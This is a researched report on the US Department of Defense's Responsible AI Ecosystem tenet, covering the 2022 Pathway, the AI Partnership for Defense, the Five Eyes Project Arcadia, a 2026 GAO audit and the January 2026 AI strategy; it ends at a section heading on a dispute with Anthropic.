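# The Responsible AI Ecosystem Tenet of the US Department of Defense and Its Work with Allies

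## How the tenet came about and what it says, 2018 to June 2022

The Responsible AI Ecosystem tenet is one of six in the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway (the Pathway), which the US Department of Defense (DoD) published on 22 June 2022. DoD has also used the title Department of War since September 2025. "Responsible AI" is the department's name for its approach to designing, building, fielding and using AI in line with five ethical principles that it adopted in 2020. Most of the Pathway covers DoD's own oversight, testing, purchasing and training, while the ecosystem tenet covers its relations with other US agencies, Congress, technology companies, universities, civil society groups and the armed forces of allied countries.

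DoD had practical reasons to include outside partners in its ethics plan. It relies for much of its AI on commercial firms, which can refuse the work. In 2018 Google pledged to give up future work on Project Maven, a DoD programme that uses AI to find objects in imagery and video. *Covington Artificial Intelligence Update* (2018), an article by the law firm Covington in National Law Review, cited this as a reason for DoD to seek ethical principles for AI. US forces also expect to fight alongside allies, and an ally that distrusts American AI may refuse to connect its own systems to it. DoD also hoped to influence other countries. In the summary of its 2018 AI strategy, it promised to share its "aims, ethical guidelines, and safety procedures" to encourage them to develop and use AI responsibly.

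### The JAIC and the five ethical principles

On 27 June 2018 Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan ordered the creation of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which became DoD's central AI office. Its main job was to speed up the adoption of AI across the armed forces, and other DoD offices had to coordinate with it on any AI initiative costing more than $15 million a year. Shanahan also told the center to strengthen partnerships within government and with industry, and to help write a governance framework for AI, as the National Law Review reported.

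The 2018 strategy treated partnerships and ethics as separate priorities. DoD planned to build partnerships by funding academic research, steering American companies towards defence problems and developing its alliances. Its plans for ethics were to publish guiding principles, fund research on more reliable and explainable AI, and consult academics, companies and "the international community". The JAIC's duties covered parts of both priorities, including ethics, safety and "multilateral coordination".

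Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's director, took the same position before a Senate subcommittee in March 2019. In his written testimony, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, Shanahan (2019) promised "multilateral cooperation on the ethical, safe, and lawful use of AI" and work on new norms of responsible behaviour. This was a small part of the testimony, which was mostly about delivering AI to predict maintenance problems in helicopters, speed up disaster relief and detect intruders on military networks.

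The principles themselves came from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the department. The board spent 15 months on them and consulted AI experts, current and former defence leaders and the public. Its reasons for recommending them, in the Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, were strategic: it expected AI to transform the character of war, and it held that national security therefore depended on keeping a competitive advantage in the technology. DoD adopted the five principles in February 2020. The wording in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* comes down to this:

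- Responsible: people use judgment and care, and they remain answerable for how DoD develops, deploys and uses AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to keep unintended bias to a minimum.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand how a system works and how its makers built it, with methods, data sources and documents that an auditor could check.
- Reliable: each system has clearly defined uses, and DoD tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as the system is in service.
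- Governable: a system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage it or switch it off if it misbehaves.

The principles cover both combat and office work. They bind only DoD's own people and systems, and they contain nothing about allies, suppliers or other governments. When DoD announced them, Jack Shanahan linked them to international competition, saying that the nation that put AI principles into practice successfully would "lead in AI for many years". Seven months later the JAIC launched the AI Partnership for Defense, a forum of defence institutions from the United States and other countries, so DoD was already working with allies on AI before any tenet required it.

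### The Hicks memo of May 2021

Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks, the department's second-ranking official, reaffirmed the five principles in a memo of 26 May 2021. The memo, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (Department of Defense, 2021), also set out six "foundational tenets" for putting them into effect.

Five of the tenets concern DoD's internal work. Governance covers oversight and accountability. Warfighter trust covers the training and testing that give troops grounds to rely on a system. The product and acquisition lifecycle tenet deals with managing risk while DoD develops and buys AI. Requirements validation involves writing Responsible AI into the formal statements of what a new system must do. The workforce tenet covers recruitment and education.

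In the ecosystem tenet, the fifth on her list, Hicks directed DoD to build "a robust national and global RAI [Responsible AI] ecosystem". Its purpose was to improve DoD's collaboration with other governments, including allies and coalition partners, and with universities, industry and other stakeholders. Hicks also wanted it to "advance global norms grounded in shared values". The 2018 strategy had treated partnerships and ethics as separate priorities, but Hicks made work with partners part of the ethics programme.

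Hicks made the JAIC the coordinator and created a Responsible AI Working Council to draft the detailed plan. Its members were colonels, naval captains and civilians of similar standing. They came from the military departments, the Joint Staff, Special Operations Command and the central Pentagon offices, including the policy office, which handles DoD's relations with foreign governments. The JAIC could admit representatives of other parts of DoD, but Hicks made no provision for members from outside the department.

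The council had 90 days to produce a first version of the Pathway and 150 days, until late October 2021, to produce the final one. Hicks asked for proposed actions "with corresponding metrics (as applicable), and timelines". She signed the finished plan on 21 June 2022, eight months after the October deadline.

### The CDAO takes over

DoD reorganised the office in charge during those eight months. On 8 December 2021 Hicks created the post of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer and a supporting office, both known as CDAO. The new office merged the JAIC with three other bodies, which dealt with data analytics, data policy and digital services, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* (2024). The office began work on 1 February 2022, and DoD closed the JAIC the same year.

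Under the Department of Defense's memo *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), the CDAO took over the existing authorities of the offices it absorbed. In that memo and the one that founded the office, Hicks wrote about strategy, digital infrastructure and removing obstacles to the use of data and AI, but did not mention Responsible AI or allies. The CDAO therefore inherited the JAIC's responsibility for the tenets without new instructions on what to do about them.

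Hicks wanted a charter ready by 1 June 2022, three weeks before the Pathway came out, but it was not ready until November 2024. In the meantime, CDAO officials and staff of DoD's Chief Information Officer told the DoD Inspector General that the lack of policy had caused confusion about the CDAO's roles and responsibilities. The charter, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), put the international work in writing by making the CDAO the leader of international engagements on data and the adoption of responsible AI, in coordination with the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. It also cancels the memos that founded the JAIC and the CDAO, but its list of cancelled documents does not include the May 2021 memo with the six tenets.

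In August 2025 DoD placed the CDAO, which had reported to the department's top two officials, under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense issued a new AI strategy focused on speed. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, states that under this strategy Responsible AI is to use models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications.

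### What the Pathway added

The Pathway is a 47-page document organised around the six tenets of the 2021 memo. It kept Hicks's description of the ecosystem tenet and added a short goal stating the result DoD wanted, as it did for the other five tenets, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon unveils long-awaited plan for implementing 'responsible AI'*. The ecosystem goal is to promote a shared understanding of how to design, develop, deploy and use AI responsibly, through engagements at home and abroad. This is more modest than Hicks's description, which called for advancing global norms, because countries can share an understanding without agreeing to anything.

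DoD used the word "ecosystem" loosely. The new office, CDAO, announced the plan in *Department's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022), under a headline about a "Trusted AI Ecosystem". In that headline, the phrase meant trustworthy AI throughout the department. The announcement named only five tenets and left out the ecosystem tenet, probably by oversight, since the plan itself has all six.

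"The department's desired end state for RAI is trust," the drafters wrote, in a passage that FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022) quoted. They argued that without trust, troops and commanders will not use AI effectively and the American public will not support its use. GAO similarly summarised the reasoning as being that Responsible AI should overcome hesitancy and so speed adoption.

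That passage about trust does not mention allies, but Hicks did when the plan came out in June 2022. In 2021 she had written that a trusted ecosystem "builds confidence with end-users, warfighters, and the American public". In her 2022 statement, she repeated the sentence almost word for word and added "international partners" to the end of the list.

The Department of Defense had two further reasons for working with other countries when it wrote the Pathway. One was that allied forces can combine their AI systems more easily if they build and test them in similar ways. Suppose a partner's drones collect images and an American model analyses them. The partner will want to know what tests the model has passed and under what conditions, and the Americans will want to know how the partner gathered and labelled the images. Shared testing and documentation practices give both sides this information.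 Combining AI systems is one part of interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces to use their data, software and equipment together.

The other reason was to set norms, or shared expectations about acceptable conduct that need not be legally binding. Hicks had argued in 2021 that American leadership in military ethics and AI safety would encourage responsible AI around the world. The two aims sometimes require different partners. Integration requires close work with a few militaries that the United States trusts with its data, while norms become stronger as more countries accept them, including countries with which the United States would never share a model. The tenet covers both aims without ranking them.

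### How the plan assigns work

Under each tenet the Pathway sets numbered tasks called lines of effort, 64 in all. Each line has an office of primary responsibility, which must see that the work gets done. Some lines have deadlines, and for the rest the responsible office sets its own. The CDAO issues guidance and policy, while the military services and other parts of DoD carry out much of the work and, as GAO noted, find the people and resources for it themselves. The Working Council coordinates the work, and Diane Staheli, the CDAO's Responsible AI chief, took charge of it day to day.

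The plan did set some deadlines. FCW reported that the Responsible AI lead in each part of DoD had six months from its approval to tell the CDAO about any significant barriers to meeting the plan's requirements, including hardware and software problems. Within a year, the leads also had to report their best examples of AI use, along with failures and ways of reducing risk.

Twelve of the 64 lines belong to the ecosystem tenet, in three groups. Group 5.1 has four lines on working with other government agencies and Congress. Group 5.2 has five on working with industry, academia and civil society. Group 5.3 has three on working with other countries, partly through the AI Partnership for Defense. Nine of the twelve lines are therefore domestic, although Hicks described the tenet in terms of a global ecosystem and global norms.

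None of the 12 lines of effort has a date or a measure of success, although FCW wrote that each of the six tenets includes estimated timelines. Hicks's instructions required timelines but asked for metrics only "as applicable". The omission is partly excusable because DoD cannot decide how fast a foreign ministry or a university will move. But it could have set dates for its own share of the work, such as drafting a plan or holding a first meeting. Without dates, nobody can say that a line of effort is late, and anyone judging the tenet has to rely on what DoD and its partners visibly did.

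The Pathway also assigned none of the 12 lines to the State Department, which conducts US diplomacy. This is probably because a deputy secretary of defense can give orders only inside DoD and the Working Council had no members from outside it. But governments settle norms largely through diplomacy, so DoD depended on the State Department for that part of the tenet. Eight months after the Pathway appeared, the State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding commitments for governments to endorse.

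## The AI Partnership for Defense since September 2020

Defence ministries and armed forces from 16 countries use the AI Partnership for Defense to compare how they are adopting AI. The Partnership was 21 months old when the Pathway made it part of the ecosystem tenet, but it still works much as it did when the JAIC set it up.

### The founding meeting

The JAIC hosted the first meeting online on 15 and 16 September 2020. About 100 officials took part, some 20 of them American, according to Breaking Defense's *13 nations meet on ethics for military AI* (2020). The 12 partner countries were those that had responded most keenly to the JAIC's approaches:

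- NATO members: Canada, Denmark, Estonia, France, Norway and the United Kingdom.
- Other countries with a US defence treaty: Australia, Japan and South Korea.
- Close partners that had no such treaty at the time: Finland, Israel and Sweden.

The delegates spent the first day on ethical principles and military uses of AI, and the second on how to apply the principles. In its announcement, the JAIC (2020) described a recurring forum where partners would discuss their policies and their difficulties in adopting AI. For the following year, the JAIC had the more ambitious aims of bringing in more countries and working towards frameworks and tools for sharing data, developing AI together and making forces more interoperable.

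Mark Beall, the JAIC's head of strategy and policy, told Breaking Defense that his personal goal was a framework for pooling data and collaborating on "very powerful, detailed algorithms". The Diplomat, a magazine on Asia-Pacific affairs, questioned how far countries could discuss such sensitive technology without breaking their own export control laws or giving up a military advantage.

Beall also said that the Partnership was "not about countering anybody" and that he would welcome it if competitors adopted responsible AI. He did not expect China or Russia to join any time soon. Secretary of Defense Mark Esper had repeatedly denounced both countries for developing or exporting AI that disrespected human rights or human control of lethal force. By May 2021 the JAIC was presenting the forum as a way to get the most from alliances "in an era of great power competition" (*DoD Joint AI Center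 Facilitates Third International AI Dialogue for Defense*, 2021). Members have announced no measures against anyone at the meetings, which fits Beall's description, but rivalry with China and Russia was part of the reason DoD valued the forum.

### The meetings, 2020 to 2025

| Meeting | Date | Host | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15–16 September 2020 | JAIC | Ethical principles |
| 2 | January 2021 | JAIC | AI-ready data |
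| 3 | 26–27 May 2021 | JAIC | Workforce |
| 4 | 20–21 October 2021 | United Kingdom | Governance |
| 5 | 2–3 March 2022 | Canada | Relations with industry and academia |
| 6 | Between March 2022 and June 2023 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 7 | 7–8 June 2023 | CDAO and Norway | High-quality data |
| 8 | Between June 2023 and April 2024 | Unknown | Possibly command and control |
| 9 | 10–11 April 2024 | CDAO | Acquisition and partnerships |
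| 10 | 28 October 2024 | CDAO, in Reston, Virginia | Putting Responsible AI into practice |
| 11 | 25 June 2025 | CDAO | AI use cases |

The CDAO's list of posts, as of January 2026, includes the fifth, seventh and ninth meetings but not the sixth or eighth. Those two must have taken place, since the office counted them when numbering the later meetings. The eighth may have covered command and control (the way commanders direct their forces), because the CDAO (2024) included it among the subjects covered so far when announcing the ninth meeting, but had not done so when announcing the seventh.

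The same list has no meeting after the eleventh. The meetings may have continued, because the office posted nothing about two earlier ones and took seven weeks to announce the eleventh. In November 2026 DoD changed the name of the host, the CDAO, to the Super Intelligence Office, but said that the mission was unchanged and existing programmes would continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

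Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore joined the partnership in May 2021, raising its membership from 13 countries to 16. The first meeting they attended opened on 26 May, the date of the Hicks memo. Beall had hoped to recruit more of the "40 to 50" friendly countries in touch with the JAIC, but the CDAO (2025) still counted 16 member institutions at the eleventh meeting.

The JAIC had aimed for three meetings a year. The Partnership roughly kept to that at first, meeting five times in 18 months, but its next six meetings were spread over more than three years. It therefore met less often after the Pathway came out than before.

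Most meetings lasted two days and combined presentations, case studies and roundtables. In January 2021 delegates worked through scenarios about data problems "from the back office to the front lines", a JAIC spokesman said in Nextgov's *Pentagon's AI Center Steers International Forum to Advance Military Tech Cooperation* (2021). The following month, Stephanie Culberson, the JAIC's head of international AI policy, gave an example of such a problem in Defense News' *For US and allies, prepping for AI warfare starts with the data* (2021). She asked whether the United States, if it went to war in Afghanistan again, would have all the data it had collected there over 20 years, and implied that it would not.

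Britain was the first country other than the United States to host a partnership meeting. Participants compared national strategies, standards, regulation and risk management, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK MOD host international AI Defence partnership forum* (2021). Five months later, the Canadians led discussions on using commercial technology and protecting AI from security threats, according to JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center Holds fifth International Dialogue for AI in Defense* (2022). At the 2025 meeting, speakers covered autonomous missions and the practical work of introducing prototypes.

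Responsible AI was the main theme of the September 2020 and October 2024 meetings, and the meeting on governance covered some of the same topics. The other six known themes concerned the ordinary work of adopting AI, such as preparing data, training staff and buying software. This is consistent with Culberson's account of how the Partnership began. In smaller talks, the JAIC had found that friendly countries shared its difficulties in expanding AI projects, educating staff and overcoming resistance to new technology.

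### A forum for exchanging practice

The Partnership has no founding treaty on public record, and its hosts have announced no binding decisions or common standards. Members do not build AI systems together. Culberson told Defense News that the purpose was to make allied militaries "AI-ready", starting with basics such as how they store data.

She did expect more to follow. Within two years, she wanted a solid foundation for AI-readiness and a way to assess whether members had reached it. She thought they might jointly develop a way to combine their data a few years on. The members also planned to set admission standards before admitting other countries. Three countries joined within months, but the JAIC did not publish the standards they had met. The hosts have not announced a readiness assessment or a shared data system either. Members could have produced some of this privately, since the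 CDAO describes the setting as confidential.

Officials in charge of the forum defended the absence of common rules. In JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center participates in the fourth International AI Dialogue*, Lieutenant General Michael Groen, Jack Shanahan's successor as JAIC director, said of AI governance that "there is not one size fits all". He thought it useful to hear how other countries approached the problem and then apply the lessons to an American solution. At the seventh meeting, John Turner, the CDAO's acting deputy for policy, similarly said that partners could adopt solutions suited to their own circumstances.

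This format has some merit because officials are more likely to admit to a failed project in a closed meeting that commits them to nothing. Culberson also wanted to avoid a forum in which the United States simply projected its own views. But if two countries learn from each other and then write different testing rules, their systems may be no easier to combine. Outsiders also cannot tell whether any ministry changed its practice because of a meeting.

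### Trabucco's three obstacles

Lena Trabucco, then a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, raised some of these difficulties within weeks of the launch in *AI Partnership for Defense is a Step in the Right Direction* (2020). She thought the Partnership was necessary and expected it to give members access to a wider pool of AI talent, but she also predicted three obstacles.

One was legal interoperability, the ability of countries to pursue a common goal under different laws. More than half of the original partners were European, and the European Union was planning stricter rules on data. Trabucco warned that sharing data might require special agreements. The Partnership has announced no shared datasets, so it has not publicly tested this. NATO's experience suggests that she was right about the general problem. Wentling reported in *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across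 NATO countries, official says* (2026) that, according to a NATO official speaking in May 2026, the alliance's 32 members share commercial data through exceptions and workarounds. *Coalition Operations*, a report by the Georgetown University research centre CSET on AI systems that help coalition commanders make decisions, found that the main obstacles were political or bureaucratic. Neither finding shows that European data law in particular is to blame.

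Trabucco was also concerned that Germany and the Netherlands had not joined, and she saw Germany's absence as a sign of a deeper split in Europe. France had raised its spending on military AI, while Germany was more reluctant and stressed AI's economic and social uses. Both missing countries joined eight months later, but the split may have remained, since a country can attend a discussion forum without changing its policy. Italy, Poland and Spain were still absent from the list of 16.

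Finally, she worried that the Partnership had no coherent strategy beyond shared values. She cited Peter Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, who argued that China had a clear vision for AI and was exporting it, and that the United States could not compete without a compelling alternative. The later record supports her on this point. The hosts chose a new theme for each meeting and published no plan linking them. The Pathway set a goal in 2022, but it was broad and had no dates or measures.

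How much the lack of a strategy matters depends on the Partnership's purpose. Trabucco assessed it as an attempt to make the United States the preferred security partner for AI and to counter China and Russia, which would require a strategy. If its purpose is for like-minded countries to learn from one another, as Beall and Culberson described, it can manage without one.

### Shared understanding without a shared vocabulary

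The tenet's goal of a shared understanding depends partly on countries agreeing on what terms such as "autonomous" and "human control" mean. They need common definitions to compare their testing rules. Without them, two ministries could agree on a sentence but carry it out differently.

In 2020, the year the Partnership began, The Diplomat noted that AI was a catch-all term for many techniques and that states had not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. In *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, Warner and Romansky (2026) argued that the armed services, government agencies and the world at large still needed a common way to talk about military AI. According to the Australian air force's summary, they argue that missing definitions and unreliable data hinder the governance of military AI more than advanced weapons do. They favour common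 definitions and shared databases as remedies.

This is evidence against any claim that DoD achieved its goal, especially as they also find the problem between American services and agencies. It is weaker evidence about the Partnership, whose 16 members may understand one another better than other countries do. Publishing an agreed glossary would still have been an easy way to spread that understanding, but the Partnership has not announced one.

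### The Pathway's three international tasks

Line 5.3.2, one of the tenet's three international lines of effort, concerns the Partnership itself. DoD carried it out by continuing the meetings, but what they achieved is harder to establish. In recorded remarks to a wider conference the day after the tenth meeting, Hicks said that allies were using DoD's Responsible AI guidelines and tools. But DoD had put its main set of tools, the Responsible AI Toolkit, online for anyone to use, so allies did not need the Partnership to get it.

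The CDAO also worked with Partnership members individually. In August 2023 its head, Craig Martell, visited Singapore, South Korea and Japan to discuss responsible AI, data and staffing. The visits produced no formal agreements, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's digital and AI chief works to deepen U.S. tech ties*. In July 2024 Singapore signed a statement of intent on data and AI with the CDAO. Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin said it would strengthen interoperability and promote responsible AI, as Vergun reported in *U.S., Singapore Cooperate on Data Analytics, Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Though modest, the statement goes further than anything the Partnership has announced as a group.

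Line 5.3.3 calls for an international workshop. This is most likely the Responsible AI in Defense Forum, which the CDAO held in Reston from 28 to 30 October 2024, more than two years after the Pathway appeared. The Partnership's tenth meeting, its first in person, filled the opening day with panels and tabletop exercises, according to CDAO's *In-Person PfD on RAI Ignites Engagement* (2024). The wider forum was open to invited people from government, industry and universities, including some from NATO countries and the Indo-Pacific. They discussed generative AI and autonomy and saw a demonstration of the Toolkit, according to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on 'responsible AI'* (2024).

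The Reston forum fits the tenet better than a larger meeting held near Washington in March 2024, because the forum also included the companies and academics whom Hicks had wanted in the ecosystem. At the March meeting, delegates from 60 countries discussed the Political Declaration, and a CDAO official presented the Toolkit. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) reported that it was a closed meeting between governments.

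Line 5.3.1 covers work with NATO, the Five Eyes (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States). It emphasises making data and software interoperable. In *How Federal Agencies Are Harnessing Artificial Intelligence*, a statement to Congress, Martell (2023) listed DoD's international channels for Responsible AI as the Partnership, NATO, the United Nations, the Five Eyes countries and AUKUS, a defence pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. He did not name the Quad, and the Partnership could not reach all of its members because India is the only Quad country outside the Partnership.

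Martell's statement shows that DoD was talking to NATO and the Five Eyes about responsible AI, but he gave no example of data or software that the talks had made interoperable. NATO members were still using workarounds in 2026, which suggests that much of this work remained unfinished.

### Project Arcadia

The Five Eyes countries have gone further with a separate project, a shared digital platform called Project Arcadia. In May 2026 their defence officials met in Washington and agreed to speed up the project. They made a "binding commitment" to use the platform for AI and for the data that commanders rely on, according to the Department of War's *Forging the Digital Battlespace* (2026). It is meant to give forces from all five countries the same up-to-date information about a battle, known as a common operating picture. DoD planned for joint development to continue until the next summit,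 in Sydney in November 2026.

Arcadia aims for the joint capability that Beall and Culberson had hoped the Partnership might eventually lead to. Its five members already share intelligence, and all but New Zealand also belong to the Partnership, which is far larger. Such a small group suits the tenet's aim of integration, but not its aim of setting norms.

The tenet should not get credit for Arcadia. DoD's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, led the American side, and the Department of War linked the project to Secretary Pete Hegseth's policy of "peace through strength". The announcement does not mention Responsible AI, ethical principles or testing. It came four months after DoD's new AI strategy had made speed the priority.

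The announcement may also have oversold the project. The Otago Daily Times' *DoW AI war project info 'delusional'* reports that analysts in New Zealand called DoD's account "delusional". In The Spinoff's *NZ joins Project Arcadia to help US with AI warfare* (2026), security analyst Paul Buchanan described Arcadia as "the latest reinvention of the wheel known as interoperability". A spokesperson for New Zealand's defence minister described it in more ordinary terms, as part of a digital modernisation programme the country had already planned.

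If the platform works as intended, its users will face the question of whose rules govern a shared system, which a discussion forum can leave open. *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) considers two NATO allies operating the same autonomous weapon system under different national rules on when it may kill. The system proposes an attack faster than a person can properly review it, and only one ally's rules permit the attack. Oktenli argues that NATO has largely made its machines work together without settling whose rules would apply or who would be accountable. He proposes that each country state its limits in machine-readable form before the allies put a shared system into service.

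## Work with government, industry and academia since June 2022

Nine of the ecosystem tenet's 12 lines of effort concern partners inside the United States, and DoD has published little about most of them. The clearest result is the public Responsible AI Toolkit. DoD's relations with industry changed sharply in early 2026, when it stopped accepting suppliers' limits on lawful military uses of AI and blacklisted Anthropic, which would not give up two of its limits.

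### Other agencies and Congress

Under line 5.1.1 of the Pathway, the CDAO must identify which parts of DoD and the intelligence community are missing from the governance bodies it leads, and plan how to recruit and keep members, according to the copy on StratML, a website that republishes government plans. The CDAO does not appear to have published such a plan.

Line 5.1.2 deals with the intelligence community, which has its own AI ethics principles. The CDAO, the Responsible AI leads in each part of DoD and the department's privacy and civil liberties official are jointly responsible for coordinating regularly with the AI ethics team of the Director of National Intelligence, so that the two sets of principles work together in practice. Some organisations, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency, belong to both DoD and the intelligence community, so a conflict between the two sets would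 put them in a difficult position. There is no public evidence of how often the officials have met or what they have agreed.

The same three owners are responsible for line 5.1.3, which covers regular coordination with the White House, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing. There is some evidence of activity on this line. CDAO officials told GAO that their policy branch takes part in interagency "sandboxes", in which staff compare AI uses with existing DoD policy to find gaps and risks. The CDAO also spent time on a government-wide effort to manage AI risks, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*.

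Coordination on buying AI has gone less well. OMB wants agencies to share what they learn through a GSA repository, but a separate GAO review found that four agencies, including DoD and GSA itself, were not prepared to do so.

Line 5.1.4 requires the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Legislative Affairs to work with the CDAO on a strategy for dealing with Congress, so that the whole department gives lawmakers a consistent message. DoD has not published one, though it would have little reason to reveal how it plans to persuade Congress. Martell's 2023 statement to Congress shows that the CDAO discussed Responsible AI with lawmakers. A Senate committee also asked GAO, in a 2024 report on the annual defence authorisation bill, to review how DoD was carrying out its Responsible AI guidance.

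### Industry, academia and civil society

The five lines in group 5.2 are supposed to build lasting cooperation outside government, a subject the Partnership had discussed at its March 2022 meeting. Under line 5.2.1, the CDAO and the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering must send the White House's National AI Initiative Office a ranked list of gaps in Responsible AI research. DoD hoped that the Department of Education, the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would then fund the work, which could have brought in academics who would not take money from the military. There is no public sign that DoD sent the list.

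Line 5.2.2 requires the CDAO to make sure that an AI advisory board authorised by Congress has experts in Responsible AI, including privacy, civil liberties and data ethics. Outside experts had no seats on the Working Council, so the board could have given them a regular way to advise DoD. There is no public evidence that DoD put such experts on the board.

Line 5.2.3 concerns funding for Responsible AI tools. The Toolkit shows that DoD spent money on tools, but not that it did so under this line. Line 3.2.4, in the tenet on products and acquisition, also required the CDAO and the military departments to fund additions to the Toolkit.

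The Toolkit began under that other tenet. The Pathway called for it to include templates for managing AI projects and guidelines from the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces. It was also to include data cards and model cards, which are standard documents that describe a dataset or a model. The Pathway committed DoD only to making the Toolkit widely available to users inside the department, so DoD went further than the plan required when it published the Toolkit.

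In October 2024, Hicks said that allies, other agencies and technology companies were using such resources. Her remark is the best public evidence that the Toolkit had some influence outside DoD, although it comes from the department that made the Toolkit. Use inside DoD may have been uneven. CDAO's self-assessment guide, *Pathway to AI Readiness*, prompts DoD organisations to ask whether they are using the Toolkit effectively. Although the public can download the Toolkit, the Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

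Line 5.2.4 covers public communication. The CDAO has posted news about the Pathway and the Partnership, but it does not appear to have published a communications strategy.

Line 5.2.5 covers rules on what DoD staff may share with outsiders. DoD must have cleared the Toolkit for release, but there is no public evidence of general rules. DoD has also had trouble getting information from industry. The Air Force told GAO that its industry partners' proprietary models were not transparent about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Without that information, DoD can't easily meet its principle that staff should understand how a system works.

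### GAO's audit

GAO published its review on 14 October 2026. Between June and August 2025 it had surveyed 10 parts of DoD about one AI use case each. The 10 parts were the five armed services within DoD, Cyber Command, Special Operations Command and three agencies that deal with military intelligence, mapping and weapons of mass destruction. DoD had reported 378 use cases by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. GAO therefore warned that its 10 cases could not show how common any problem was across the department.

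Nine of the 10 organisations had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in their guidance. But in answers about particular systems, four respondents said that none of the requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI tenets, as EconoTimes reported. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs once it was in use.

GAO also reviewed the Pathway. As of April 2026, nearly four years after the plan came out, CDAO records listed 29 of its 64 lines of effort as incomplete. That total covers all six tenets without separating out the ecosystem lines, so it could include all 12 of them or none. For some lines, "incomplete" may mean little because the task, such as coordinating regularly with another agency, never ends.

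CDAO officials acknowledged that the Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which they attributed to other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of DoD told GAO that they had problems during those months that the council could have helped with. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating work under the Pathway, and the Air Force struggled to learn from other organisations' practices while it was building its own governance structure. DoD did meet with allies through the Partnership during this gap, in June 2025.

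The council still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again. A 2023 memo gave the CDAO 10 Responsible AI posts, including one for an AI ethicist, but the office had filled only three by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). CDAO officials did not expect to fill the rest while the office was restructuring.

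GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and deal with its staffing needs. DoD agreed with both recommendations in an email, but they were still open in late October 2026. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering DoD to carry out earlier GAO recommendations on AI collaboration and staffing, which were still open as of May 2026.

### The CDAO's new place in the department

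The restructuring followed DoD's decision in August 2025 to put the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The argument for the move is that this official oversees much of DoD's other work on new technology. The January 2026 AI strategy also gave the Under Secretary, Emil Michael, more power to clear obstacles. Any part of DoD that refuses the CDAO's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal to him, and he has a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by law.

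The case against the move is that the CDAO no longer reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, who can give orders across the department. An under secretary has less authority over the policy and acquisition offices, whose help the CDAO needs for much of its Responsible AI work. The move also put Responsible AI under an official whose main task was to speed things up, and the restructuring made it harder to fill the vacant posts.

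The council stopped meeting while the CDAO still reported to the Deputy Secretary, and it resumed in the month that reporting line changed. The change may have weakened the Responsible AI programme, but some of the neglect had begun earlier.

### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) issued a six-page AI strategy on 9 January in which Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth redefined Responsible AI under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth rejected usage limits on lawful military work and barred models with ideological "tuning" that stops them from giving objectively truthful answers.

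Hegseth gave the CDAO 90 days to create benchmarks for objectivity and make them a main criterion for choosing models. He gave DoD's acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

The Pathway had also called for standard contract language, but to hold suppliers to DoD's standards. Its clauses would have let the government test a supplier's AI independently and get a quick remedy if DoD could not use it in line with the ethical principles. Hegseth's clause prevents suppliers from imposing their own standards on DoD. In principle, a contract could contain both kinds of clause.

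Hegseth did not repeal the five ethical principles or the Pathway, and the strategy does not mention them. But he told the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy into line with his directives. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and listed testing and certification among the areas where DoD had to remove "blockers". The principle that DoD should test each system throughout its service life therefore still stands, but officials have more reason to cut testing short.

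The strategy mentions allies in a single sentence, a promise to "leverage" their access, capabilities, investments and insights in support of shared objectives. It does not mention common standards or norms. This is far from Hicks's aim of advancing global norms and consistent with the US refusal to endorse the text of the 2026 REAIM summit on military AI.

The strategy also made DoD more dependent on AI companies. Hegseth wanted DoD to use the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and only a few firms can provide these models. At the same time, he was giving those firms less say over how DoD used their products.

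### The dispute with Anthropic

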